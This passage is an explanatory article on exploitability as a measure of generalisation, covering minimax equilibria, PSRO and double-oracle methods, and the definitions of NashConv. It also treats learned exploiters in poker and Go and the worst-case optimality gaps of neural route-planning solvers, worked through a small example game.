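# Exploitability as a measure of generalisation: training and mixing populations of best-responding agents

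## Games, best responses and the limits of a fixed training opponent

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can gain against that player than the opponent would get if both sides played as well as possible. Machine learning researchers use it to judge agents that learn by playing, because an agent's results against its training opponents can be a poor predictor of its results against others. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that agents that learn together can overfit to each other's behaviour and then do badly with other agents.

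The same difficulty arises outside board games and video games. A neural network that plans routes may find nearly the shortest ones on maps like those it was trained on, but much longer ones on other kinds of map. Some researchers therefore treat the choice of map as an opponent's move. On this view, a planner generalises well if no choice of map makes its routes much longer than the shortest ones, so exploitability becomes a measure of generalisation.

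### Zero-sum games and their equilibria

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy, or strategy, specifies what a player does in every possible situation. A trained neural network is a policy, and so is "always play rock". If both players have finitely many policies, a table can represent the whole game, with a row for each of the first player's policies and a column for each of the second's. Each entry is the row player's winnings for that pair of policies. The table is small for rock-paper-scissors and far too large to write out for chess, but the definitions only require that it exist in principle.

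| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. For example, paper is the best response to rock. A player can also use a mixture, or mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over policies. The player draws one policy from it at the start of each game, and the mixture's payoff is the average over the draws. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Rock then earns 0 on average, paper earns 1/4 and scissors loses 1/4, so paper is again the best response. A mixture can never do better than the best policy in it, because its payoff is a weighted average of theirs. The search for a best response can therefore be limited to single policies.

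A Nash equilibrium is a pair of mixtures that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. Rock-paper-scissors has only one, in which both players choose each policy with probability one third. Every policy then earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching.

In zero-sum games equilibria have a further property, which rests on the minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let V(p, q) be the average amount that the first player loses to the second when the first plays mixture p and the second plays mixture q. If the first player has to announce p before the second chooses, the best it can do is the smallest, over all p, of the largest loss that any q can inflict. If the second player has to announce first, the corresponding figure is the largest, over all q, of the smallest loss that any p can secure. Choosing last cannot hurt, so the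 second figure is never above the first. The theorem states that with finitely many policies the two are equal:

min over p of max over q of V(p, q) = max over q of min over p of V(p, q)

The common number is the value of the game. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the payoff that the first player can guarantee with an equilibrium strategy, whatever the other player does. Without mixtures, the theorem's equality can fail, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces a single policy loses 1 every time. Some games with infinitely many policies have no value. A strategy that guarantees the value can also fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the one-third mixture averages zero even against an opponent who always plays rock.

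### Why training against the latest opponent can go in circles

In some games, a single training opponent is enough. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) calls a game transitive if every policy v has a rating f(v) and the payoff of v against w is f(v) − f(w). The policy with the highest rating is then a best response to every opponent, so the choice of training opponent doesn't change which policy is best, though it can still affect learning. If ratings determine the probability of winning, as in the Elo system for chess, a learner far ahead of its opponent wins almost every game and gets hardly any signal about how to improve. Self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version, avoids this by supplying an opponent of the right strength at every stage. It has produced superhuman agents in chess and Go, according to *Robust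 Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025).

Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive. Scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, but scissors loses to rock, and no set of ratings can reproduce that. An agent that starts with rock and repeatedly trains a best response to its latest version moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the one before it, so someone who compares only consecutive versions will see steady progress, even though the agent has made none after three rounds. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this error to the assumption that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats earlier versions.

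Learners that take small steps can have the same problem. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes the standard result for gradient learning, in which each player keeps adjusting its mixture in the direction that raises its own payoff. The pair of mixtures orbits the equilibrium and never settles, although its average over time converges. The average is of limited use to developers who train a large network, because they keep the last network. Savcı's remedy gave an advantage only in games where plain self-play cycles, which does not happen in every game.

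Most games of interest lie between the extremes. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game (one in which both players have the same policies to choose from) is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Even chess, where ratings work fairly well, has a cyclic part. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang measured it in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021), using data from the online chess servers Lichess and FICS to count the rock-paper-scissors cycles that include each strategy.

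One way to escape this cycle is to keep the old opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that starts with rock, then adds paper and then scissors, as in self-play, but keeps every policy and solves the game among them at each step. Once it has all three, the solution is to play each one third of the time, and no best response can beat that mixture.

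### Route planning as a game

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city on a list once, given the distances between them. No known method finds that trip quickly in every case, so many practical solvers, both hand-written procedures and trained neural networks, return a trip that is nearly the shortest.

The usual yardstick for such a solver is the optimality gap:

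gap = (length of the solver's trip − length of the shortest trip) / length of the shortest trip

If the shortest trip is 100 km, a trip of 105 km has a gap of 5 per cent. For a set of instances (individual problems, each with its own cities), *GeoRouteNet* (2026) gives the common formula, which averages the gaps of the individual instances, so a small map counts as much as a large one. The shortest trip is not always known. *GeoRouteNet* takes its reference lengths from Concorde, an exact solver, while *MixRoute* (2026) measures most of its gaps against LKH3, a strong heuristic whose answers need not be optimal.

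In *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Improving Generalization Ability of TSP Solvers*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) used this measure as the payoff in a game. One player chooses a solver, and the other, the generator, chooses a probability distribution over instances, which in their version covers both the number of cities and their positions. The generator's payoff is the average gap and the solver's is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum. It is not symmetric, because a solver cannot act as the generator, so an agent cannot play against a copy of itself. The counterpart of self-play is to train the two players in turn, each against the latest version of the other.

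In this game, a solver that trains only on cities placed uniformly at random in a square is like an agent that trains against one opponent. Wang and colleagues note that most earlier work trained solvers this way, although the uniform distribution is only one of many policies available to the generator. *GeoRouteNet* still trains on 50 uniform cities, and *MixRoute* treats solvers trained only on uniform instances as a standard category for comparison. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) warns that solvers typically train on narrow distributions and may overfit to them, and adds that nobody yet systematically understands how the training distribution affects performance.

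A solver trained on a single distribution can still generalise to others, however. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) trained every model only on maps of 100 uniformly distributed cities. The larger models kept their gaps below 1.3 per cent on maps of 1,000 cities, whether the layout was uniform, "explosion" (cities pushed away from a point) or "implosion" (cities pulled towards one). On the uniform maps of 1,000 cities, the gap fell from 2.172 per cent for the smallest model to 0.576 per cent for the largest. But these test layouts were fixed, and a generator that searches for a solver's weaknesses may find layouts with larger gaps.

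### A three-by-three example

A small invented game has all of these features. There are three solvers and three generators, and the entries are average optimality gaps in per cent. The solver player tries to minimise the gap, and the generator player tries to maximise it.

| | G1 | G2 | G3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| S2 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| S3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

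If G1 stands for uniformly random cities, training on them would produce solver S1. S1's gap is 1 per cent against G1, the lowest in the table, and 9 per cent against G2.

Training against the latest opponent fails here much as it does in rock-paper-scissors. The generator that hurts S1 most is G2, and the best response to G2 is S2. The generator that hurts S2 most is G1, and the best response to G1 is S1, so training returns to S1 and the cycle repeats. Straight after its own training, S1 has a gap of 1 per cent and S2 a gap of 3 per cent, but the next generator raises these to 9 and 7. Training never reaches S3, because S3 is not the best response to any single generator. It is the best response to some mixtures. For example, if the generator plays G1 and G2 half the time each, S1 and S2 both average 5 per cent and S3 averages 4.

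No single solver has a worst-case gap below 7 per cent, the figure for S2. G2 guarantees the largest gap of any single generator, 3 per cent, because S1 reduces the gap on G1 to 1 per cent and S2 reduces the gap on G3 to 2 per cent. The value of the game lies between 3 and 7 per cent, and the players must mix their strategies to reach it.

To find the solver's mixture, let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities of S1, S2 and S3, and look for a mixture with the same average gap against every generator. Equal gaps against G1 and G2 require

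p1 + 7·p2 + 4·p3 = 9·p1 + 3·p2 + 4·p3,

which gives p2 = 2·p1. Equal gaps against G2 and G3 require

9·p1 + 3·p2 + 4·p3 = 6·p1 + 2·p2 + 12·p3,

which gives 3·p1 + p2 = 8·p3, and hence p3 = (5/8)·p1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so they are 8/29, 16/29 and 5/29. Against G1 the average gap is (8·1 + 16·7 + 5·4)/29 = 140/29, about 4.83 per cent, and it is the same against G2 and G3.

The same reasoning for the generator gives a mixture of G1, G2 and G3 with probabilities 14/29, 12/29 and 3/29. Against this mixture, S1 has an average gap of (14·1 + 12·9 + 3·6)/29 = 140/29, and so do S2 and S3. The average gap is at most 140/29 when the solver plays its mixture and at least 140/29 when the generator plays its own, whatever the other player does. This proves that the two mixtures are an equilibrium and that the value of the game is 140/29.

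The mixture thus guarantees a gap of at most 4.83 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the best single solver. It uses S3 with a probability of about 17 per cent, even though S3 has the worst single entry in the table and the alternating procedure never finds it. However, the 4.83 per cent is an average over the draw. On instances from G3, the player still gets an average gap of 6, 2 or 12 per cent, depending on which solver is drawn. The guarantee also assumes that the generator must choose before it sees the draw. A generator that saw the draw first would answer S1 with G2, S2 with G1 and S3 with G3, which would bring back the worst cases of 9, 7 and 12 per cent.

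### Where the ideas come from

This work builds on von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, trace the general notion of equilibrium to John Nash in 1950 and fictitious play to George Brown in 1951. In fictitious play, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play, and in finite two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to equilibrium. In 2003 McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the double oracle method for a robot that has to cross a building without knowing where an adversary has placed the cameras. The method solves a small game exactly, adds each side's best response and repeats. Bighashdel and colleagues recount that researchers in co-evolution, who breed competing populations of programs,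 were developing similar methods at about the same time. In 2017 Lanctot and colleagues published policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which replaced exact best responses with learned ones, and in 2021 Wang and colleagues applied PSRO to the game between solver and generator.

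## What exploitability measures and how it is computed

Papers on learning in games use "exploitability" for three different quantities. All three depend on best responses and are zero at an equilibrium, but they differ away from equilibrium, and only one describes the solver alone.

### Sum, average and one-sided worst case

Let p be the solver's mixture and q the generator's, and let V(p, q) be the average gap when the two meet. If the generator switches to a best response, the gap rises to the maximum of V(p, q′) over all q′. If the solver switches instead, the gap falls to the minimum of V(p′, q) over all p′. Each player's gain from switching alone is therefore

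solver's gain = V(p, q) − min over p′ of V(p′, q)

generator's gain = max over q′ of V(p, q′) − V(p, q)

The sum of these gains goes by the name NashConv. In the sum V(p, q) cancels, which leaves

NashConv(p, q) = max over q′ of V(p, q′) − min over p′ of V(p′, q)

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) calls this sum exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) instead define exploitability as the sum divided by the number of players. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) defines it as the sum but reports half of the sum in its experiments, scaled by the largest payoff in the game. The same pair of strategies can therefore have an exploitability of 2 in one paper and 1 in another.

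The third quantity looks at one player only and compares its worst case with the value of the game, v:

solver's one-sided exploitability = max over q′ of V(p, q′) − v

generator's one-sided exploitability = v − min over p′ of V(p′, q)

These two also sum to NashConv because v cancels. Timbers and colleagues also use this meaning, describing a policy's exploitability as its worst-case loss relative to equilibrium play.

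In the three-by-three game, suppose the solver plays S1 and S2 equally often, and the generator does the same with G1 and G2. The average gap is 5 per cent. The solver's mixture has a gap of 4 against G1, 6 against G2 and 4 against G3, so the generator's best response is G2. The solver's best response to the generator's mixture is S3, with a gap of 4. The value of the game is about 4.83.

| Measure | Calculation | Percentage points |
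|---|---|---|
| Solver's gain from switching | 5 − 4 | 1 |
| Generator's gain from switching | 6 − 5 | 1 |
| NashConv (sum) | 6 − 4 | 2 |
| Average over players | 2 / 2 | 1 |
| Solver, one-sided | 6 − 4.83 | 1.17 |
| Generator, one-sided | 4.83 − 4 | 0.83 |

The one-sided figures require the value of the game, which is usually unknown for large games, while NashConv and the average require only the two best responses. In poker, however, the value is zero by symmetry if the players take turns in each seat, so a policy's one-sided exploitability is what it loses to its worst-case opponent.

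### Why zero exploitability means equilibrium

Neither player's gain from switching can be negative, because a player can always keep its current mixture. The sum of the two gains is therefore zero exactly when neither player can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

In a zero-sum game, a small NashConv is also informative. The worst case for any solver mixture is at least v, and the lowest gap any solver can achieve against a generator mixture is at most v. If NashConv is ε, both numbers lie within ε of v. In the example, a NashConv of 2 shows that the solver's worst case is at most 2 points above v, even if v is unknown.

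If the solver's one-sided exploitability is zero, its mixture guarantees v against every generator. Pairing it with any equilibrium mixture of the generator gives a NashConv of v − v = 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. The solver's mixture is therefore as good as possible in the worst case, however weak the generator it trained against.

### When the average falls and the solver has not improved

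Averaging over the players suits an agent that plays both sides. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes the averaged figure as the expected winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games in each seat. One of the paper's games is Dark Hex on a 3×3 board, in which the players cannot see each other's pieces and the first mover can always win. A result from one seat would mostly measure that seat's advantage. Averaging cancels this advantage, and when the average is zero, no opponent can do better than break even over both seats.

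Wang and colleagues use the same averaged definition for their route-planning game, but the two sides of that game are different agents, a solver and a generator. A user who wants to plan routes needs only a good solver.

Suppose the solver in the example keeps its mixture of S1 and S2, while the generator improves to its equilibrium mixture, against which every solver has a gap of 4.83 per cent. NashConv then falls from 2 to 6 − 4.83 = 1.17 and the average from 1 to 0.59, although the solver's worst case is still 6 per cent. The average can fall even if the solver gets worse. If the solver changes its mixture to 60 per cent S1 and 40 per cent S2, its gap against G2 rises to 6.6 per cent. If the generator plays its equilibrium mixture, the average is (6.6 − 4.83)/2 = 0.89, still below the original 1.

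The solver's one-sided exploitability can never exceed NashConv, which is twice the average, so an average close to zero guarantees that the solver's exploitability is also close to zero. A decrease in the average is weaker evidence about the solver. Wang and colleagues report that exploitability decreases during training, but the average alone cannot show how much of that decrease came from better solvers. Measuring the solvers' contribution requires the solver's worst-case gap on its own.

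### Restricted and full games

Methods that grow a population of policies usually work with a restricted game, in which each player may use only the policies found so far. Restricted-game exploitability is computed using best responses from the current populations. Full-game exploitability allows any possible policy as a best response. The restricted figure is easy to compute and never larger than the full one.

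Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki state the difference exactly. For each player, they take the payoff of the best response in the full game and subtract the payoff of the best response in the population. The result is what the player could gain from policies that nobody has discovered yet. Then, with exploitability as the sum over players,

full-game exploitability = restricted-game exploitability + solver's undiscovered gain + generator's undiscovered gain

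In the example, suppose the solver's population is S1 and S2, the generator's is G1 and G2, and both players mix evenly as before. Within these populations, the generator can raise the gap from 5 to 6 and the solver cannot lower it, so restricted-game exploitability is 1. G3 would not help the generator, but S3 would lower the gap from 5 to 4. The undiscovered gains are therefore 0 for the generator and 1 for the solver, and the total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, as in the table.

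More training on the same populations can remove only the restricted-game part of exploitability. At the equilibrium of this restricted game, the solver plays S1 one third of the time and S2 two thirds, while the generator still mixes evenly. Exploitability is then zero in the restricted game but 1 in the full game, because S3 remains undiscovered.

The guarantee in *Virtual Double Oracle* has the same limit. The method adds policies to its populations while the players keep adjusting their mixtures. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki prove that restricted-game exploitability shrinks in proportion to the square root of k/T, where k is the size of the larger population and T is the number of rounds, if new policies do not disturb the mixtures too much. They prove no such rate for the undiscovered part, and recommend measuring it with an exact best response to the final mixtures.

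A population can also contain the strategies for a less exploitable mixture than the one the players used. A separate measure, population exploitability, is the lowest full-game exploitability that any mixture over the population can reach. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, two versions of the method needed about 20 best-response queries to find populations whose restricted equilibrium had a full-game exploitability of practically zero. In the better of the two versions, the average mixture that the players had used still had an exploitability of 0.0012 after 200 queries.

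### Exact best responses

In a game small enough to write as a table, finding a best response only requires calculating the average payoff of each policy and choosing the highest. Poker and Go need another method, because a policy in these games specifies a choice for every situation that can arise, so there are far too many policies to check one by one. The usual method uses the game tree, which branches at every move and chance event. Because the opponent's policy is fixed, the opponent's moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The calculation works backwards from the ends of the tree, where the payoffs are known, and selects the action with the highest average payoff at each of the player's own decisions.

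*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that one such pass is enough when the opponent is fixed, so the iterative methods used to find equilibria are unnecessary. Hidden information makes the pass more complicated. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so they must choose the same action in all the positions that look alike to them, which together form an information state. The calculation weights each of these positions by the probability that chance and the opponent's policy lead to it, and selects the action that is best on average.

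However, the pass has to cover the whole tree. According to Timbers and colleagues, two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has about 10^14 decision points. Poker researchers computed exact exploitability in this game in 2011. The no-limit version has about 10^160 decision points and Go about 10^170, far too many to visit.

### Learned best responses and the lower-bound problem

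For such games, researchers train an agent, called an exploiter, to beat the policy under test. The exploiter's result is a lower bound on what the best response would win, because the best response does at least as well as any other opponent. But a poor result may mean either that the policy is strong or that the exploiter is weak.

In the example, suppose that the solver mixes S1 and S2 evenly, and that the search for a generator finds G1 and G3 but misses G2. G1 and G3 both have a gap of 4 per cent against this mixture, so the solver's worst case appears to be 4 per cent when it is actually 6. The estimate is below the value of the game, so the solver's one-sided exploitability comes out as −0.83, although true exploitability cannot be negative. The negative sign shows that the exploiter is weak, but an estimate that is too low and still positive cannot be recognised as wrong from the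 figure alone.

Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki note that the error is limited if the quality of the responses is known. If the two payoffs are within ε₁ and ε₂ of the best possible, the estimate of the sum is within ε₁ + ε₂ of the truth. Training a neural network normally provides no such ε. The program search in *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026), which returns approximate best responses for both solvers and generators, doesn't provide one either. In route planning, if the generator may choose any distribution, its exact best response is to play the map with the largest gap every time. Finding that map would require searching all possible placements of the cities and knowing the shortest trip for each.

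Before learned exploiters, poker researchers relied on a shortcut called local best response. It looks only a short way ahead and estimates the rest with a simple rule, such as assuming that both players will check or call until the end. Timbers and colleagues collected examples of how much the result depends on which bets the exploiter may consider. Against one fixed policy, the exploiter's winnings ranged from −867 to 46 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. Against another, they ranged from 496 to 3,763.

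### A learned exploiter for poker and Go

Timbers and colleagues built an exploiter that does not depend on knowledge of poker. Fixing the tested agent's policy turns the game into an ordinary single-player learning problem. The exploiter trains a neural network to suggest moves and estimate results, and uses it in a tree search that simulates many continuations before each decision. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the tested agent's policy. In games with hidden cards, it also uses that policy and Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible hand is, then samples hands from those probabilities.

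They first checked the exploiter on policies whose best response was known or could be assumed. Against players who moved at random, it obtained at least 90 per cent of the best possible result in all 13 games. Against approximate equilibria of seven small games, it obtained 94.9 to 99.9 per cent. Against a random player in limit hold'em, where the exact NashConv is 8,800 thousandths of a big blind, the learned exploiter found 7,960 and local best response found 5,690.

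These opponents were weak or the games small, and the results for a strong poker program were less reassuring. The exploiter won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, a no-limit hold'em program. That is a heavy defeat, since a player who folds every hand loses only 750. But in an earlier study, local best response had won 4,020 from the original Slumbot when limited to checking or calling in the first two betting rounds, and at most 763 without that limit. If the reconstruction is faithful, the learned exploiter won less than a third of what researchers already knew Slumbot could lose, and nobody knows how much larger its true exploitability is.

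The experiments in Go show the same problem more clearly. Timbers and colleagues trained two agents with the method of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play system for chess, shogi and Go. The standard agent learned to predict the final result of each game, as in the original AlphaZero, while the variant learned from predictions 25 steps further on. The standard agent won only 23.25 per cent of their direct matches. But the exploiter won about 20 per cent of its games against the standard agent and about 40 per cent against the variant, which suggested that the standard agent was harder to exploit.

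Neither figure shows that an agent was exploitable. If the players alternate colours, equilibrium play wins at least half the games on average, so these exploiters did worse than an equilibrium player would have. Timbers and colleagues then trained the exploiter in stages, first against AlphaZero with one simulated continuation per move, then with 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally the full 800. Its win rate rose to around 90 per cent, although AlphaZero's own training had not changed. The comparison of 20 with 40 per cent is therefore poor evidence about which agent has the larger weakness.

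Training an exploiter can show how hard a policy's weaknesses are to find, which exact exploitability does not measure. In Leduc poker, which uses a six-card deck, always folding has an exploitability of 1 and a rough approximation of the equilibrium has 1.01, but the exploiter took longer to learn to beat the approximation. Timbers and colleagues also concede that real opponents may not have enough access to an agent to search for its flaws as thoroughly as the exploiter does.

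### Exact tools since 2025

Rudolph and colleagues extended the exact computation of exploitability to larger games with a software package called exp-a-spiel, which they wrote to compare training methods over 7,000 runs. It covers five games: Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex with hidden pieces. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states, compared with 936 in Leduc poker, which most earlier papers relied on.

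Rudolph and colleagues argue that such tiny games test the wrong ability. An agent succeeds in them by learning near-exact probabilities for a few situations that recur, but in a large game it must play well in a vast number of situations it never met in training.

The package avoids the full tree by describing each policy as a list of the player's possible action sequences, with the probability that the policy assigns to each. If x and y are the two players' lists and A contains the payoffs for pairs of sequences, the expected payoff is xᵀAy. The calculation has three steps:

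1. Convert both policies into x and y.
2. Compute Ay, which shows what each of the first player's sequences earns against the second player's fixed policy, and −Aᵀx, which does the same for the second player.
3. Work backwards through each player's information states, select the best action at each, and add the two resulting payoffs. Half the sum is the exploitability in the paper's convention.

These lists are roughly a thousand times smaller than the tree, and the program generates the entries of A as needed instead of storing the whole matrix. On a 24-core server with 256 GB of memory, computing best responses took 11 seconds in Liar's Dice and 27 to 47 seconds in the board games. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such research, ran out of memory on all five games.

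*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses exact best responses to decide whether to accept a solution. In its game, a defender inspects three targets and an attacker attacks three, with payoffs that change from day to day. A model trained on earlier problems supplies 50 starting policies for each side. The program solves the game restricted to these policies, then checks every possible attack against the defender's mixture and every possible inspection plan against the attacker's. The difference between the highest and lowest losses is NashConv, so the check does not require the value of the game. If NashConv is at most 5 per cent of a payoff scale, the program accepts the pair of mixtures. Otherwise it adds the best responses to the restricted game and repeats the process.

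Poor suggestions can therefore slow the program down, but they cannot produce a false certificate as long as it solves the restricted games and finds the best responses exactly. In the largest version, with 40 targets and 9,880 policies per player, the program certified all 150 test problems within ten rounds of additions. It needed 4.4 best-response calculations on average, versus 9.3 when a hand-written rule chose the starting policies.

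The check has to cover both players. At the restricted equilibrium of S1, S2, G1 and G2, the generator cannot gain anything, so a check of the generator alone would accept the solver's mixture. That mixture has a worst case of 5 per cent, but the solver could achieve 4.83 per cent with S3. When Wang, Liu and colleagues checked only the attacker in their smallest games, one version of the program had a false-acceptance rate of 8.6 per cent.

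A certificate applies to one set of payoffs, but Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the NashConv of a given pair changes by at most 2δ. The same bound covers measurement error, so if every gap in a solver–generator table is accurate to within half a percentage point, NashConv is accurate to within one point. The bound covers only the policies in the table. In the inspection game, the program can check all 9,880 ways to choose 3 targets out of 40, but nobody can list every map or every neural network.

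## Worst-case performance as a meaning of generalisation

Nobody can test a solver on every map, so a claim that it generalises has to rest on an argument. Wang and colleagues base their argument on the equilibrium. A mixture with low exploitability has a limited worst case, and they suggest that limiting the worst case is, to some extent, what generalisation means. Most machine learning researchers use the word to mean good average performance on cases kept out of training, and the same solvers can rank differently under the two meanings.

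### From low exploitability to a guarantee

The argument needs four premises:

- Coverage: every condition that the solver will meet after training is a move that the generator could have made.
- Payoff: the generator's payoff measures the harm that the user wants to avoid.
- Search: someone has found the generator's best response to the solver's mixture, or an upper limit on what it could achieve.
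- Size: the resulting worst case is small enough to be useful.

Let p be the solver's mixture, e(p) its one-sided exploitability and v the value of the game. For every distribution of maps D that the generator could choose,

V(p, D) ≤ max over q of V(p, q) = v + e(p)

The inequality holds because no move does better than the best one, so it holds even if the solver never trained on D. In the three-by-three game, the equilibrium mixture's limit of 4.83 per cent applies to every blend of G1, G2 and G3, including blends not used in training.

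Coverage is the most demanding premise. Suppose users bring maps from a fourth source, G4, on which S1, S2 and S3 have gaps of 20, 6 and 10 per cent. The old equilibrium mixture's average gap on G4 is (8·20 + 16·6 + 5·10)/29, or 10.55 per cent. This is more than twice the supposed limit, although the mixture's exploitability in the original game is still zero. Wang and colleagues state this condition themselves, promising a level of performance only on distributions their generator can produce. Their generator adds random noise to uniformly placed cities, so it cannot reliably produce cities on a regular grid, for example.

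A distribution just outside the generator's reach does less damage. Let D′ be a distribution that the generator can produce, and let t be the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any set of maps. If no gap exceeds B, then

V(p, D) ≤ v + e(p) + B·t

If B is 100 per cent and t is 0.05, the limit rises by 5 percentage points. But t can be close to 1 for maps of visibly different kinds, and the formula then gives no useful limit.

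Searching with a learned generator can miss the worst case, so it gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, as in the tests with poker and Go exploiters, while a guarantee needs an upper bound.

The size premise matters because exploitability measures the distance from v, not from zero. If G4 joins the generator's options, the solver's best mixture becomes 6/7 S2 and 1/7 S3, and the value of the game rises from 4.83 to 6.57 per cent. Each mixture has zero exploitability in its own game, but the new one has a larger guaranteed gap. Exploitability figures from games with different generators therefore cannot show which solver generalises better. The worst-case gap is more informative, if each figure comes with a description of what the generator could do.

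### Average performance on held-out cases

The usual test of generalisation in machine learning takes cases from some source, keeps part of them out of training and reports the average result on that part. Chong, Tiño and Yao (2008), in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning*, carried this idea over to agents that evolve by playing each other. They define the generalisation performance of strategy i as its expected result against opponents drawn from a distribution P:

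G(i) = sum over opponents j of P(j)·G(i, j)

Here G(i, j) is the result of i against j. Because most games have too many strategies to try them all, Chong and colleagues estimate G(i) from N randomly drawn opponents. If results lie within a range of width R, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

probability that the estimate is off by ε or more ≤ R² / (4·N·ε²)

With 1,000 opponents, the chance that the estimate is off by 5 per cent of the range or more is at most one in ten. This bound does not depend on the number of strategies in the game. That is useful in one of their examples, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with four levels of cooperation, which has about 17 billion strategies even if each may react only to the previous round.

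Random sampling can estimate a policy's average performance accurately, but it cannot reliably find the worst case. If one opponent in a million beats the policy every time, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Missing that opponent hardly changes the estimated average because it is so rare.

The two definitions disagree in the running example. Suppose the three original generators are equally likely:

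| Solver | Average gap | Worst-case gap |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 5.33 | 9 |
| S2 | 4.00 | 7 |
| S3 | 6.67 | 12 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 4.83 | 4.83 |

S2 is best on average, beating the equilibrium mixture by 0.83 points, but the mixture is better by 2.17 points in the worst case. S2 stays ahead on average until G1 supplies about 52 per cent of the maps, if G2 and G3 split the rest equally. A delivery company that knows its maps well should therefore prefer S2, while a company that cannot rule out a long run of G1 maps has a reason to accept worse average performance in return for the mixture's guarantee.

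An average also depends on the choice of P. Chong and colleagues note that many randomly drawn strategies may be poor or mediocre, so a good average against them may mean little. They therefore built a second test set of strong opponents, each the best strategy found in a search over many more strategies than the training process could examine. In the prisoner's dilemma, the evolved strategies scored lower against these opponents than against random ones. Stronger test opponents bring the average closer to a worst case, but it is still an average over opponents that someone has already found.

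### Yao's principle

Computer scientists have an exact theory of algorithms that face a distribution of inputs. In 1977 Andrew Yao (not the Yao who worked with Chong) applied von Neumann's minimax theorem to the cost of algorithms. A deterministic algorithm takes the same steps every time it receives the same input. A randomised algorithm can be viewed as a mixture of deterministic ones. With finitely many algorithms and inputs,

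min over randomised R of max over inputs x of E[cost(R, x)] = max over distributions D of min over deterministic A of E[cost(A, x)], with x drawn from D

The left side is the worst-case performance of the best randomised algorithm, and the right side is the average performance of the best deterministic algorithm on inputs drawn from the hardest distribution.

One half of the equality has a two-step proof. R's cost on its worst input is at least its average cost on inputs from any D. That average cost is itself a weighted average of the deterministic algorithms' average costs on D, so it is at least the lowest of them. Any distribution therefore gives a lower bound on the worst-case cost of every randomised algorithm. In the three-by-three game, the best solver against equally likely generators is S2, with an average of 4 per cent, so no mixture of the three solvers can guarantee less than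 4 per cent. The generator's equilibrium mixture raises this bound to 4.83 per cent, and the solver's equilibrium mixture attains it.

The principle links the two meanings of generalisation because it equates the best possible worst-case guarantee with the best average performance on the hardest distribution. Training one solver on that distribution may not be enough to achieve the guarantee. S1, S2 and S3 all average 4.83 per cent on the generator's equilibrium mixture, but each alone has a worst case of at least 7 per cent.

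The value also depends on which algorithms the solver player may use. If the player could choose Concorde, the exact solver, its gap would be zero on every map, so the value of the game would also be zero. Researchers study the game because they want much faster solvers. The value they estimate applies to a certain class of fast solvers and doesn't limit how well a different kind of solver could do.

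### An unrestricted generator plays one map

A generator that can choose any distribution over maps does best against a fixed solver or mixture by always playing the map with the largest gap, because the average gap cannot exceed the largest.

This can make a large difference. S3's average gap of 12 per cent on G3 might consist of a 2 per cent gap on nine maps out of ten and a 102 per cent gap on the tenth. A generator that has to play G3 as a whole would then obtain a gap of 12 per cent, while one that may pick individual maps would obtain 102 per cent. A guarantee for distributions therefore does not necessarily hold for each map. A guarantee for each map exists in principle, but a few unusual maps may make it too loose to be useful.

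Collapse to one map is also bad for training. If the generator repeats a map, the solver can memorise its shortest trip without learning to plan. The generator then switches to another map, and this cycle can continue for a long time. At an equilibrium the generator would normally mix many maps, because a solver could prepare for a single one, but training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

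Designers can prevent collapse by limiting the generator to distributions with some spread. Wang and colleagues do this implicitly, since their generator starts from a fresh uniform map each time and then perturbs it. But every such limit leaves the generator fewer distributions to choose from, which weakens the coverage premise.

### Why the payoff must be a gap

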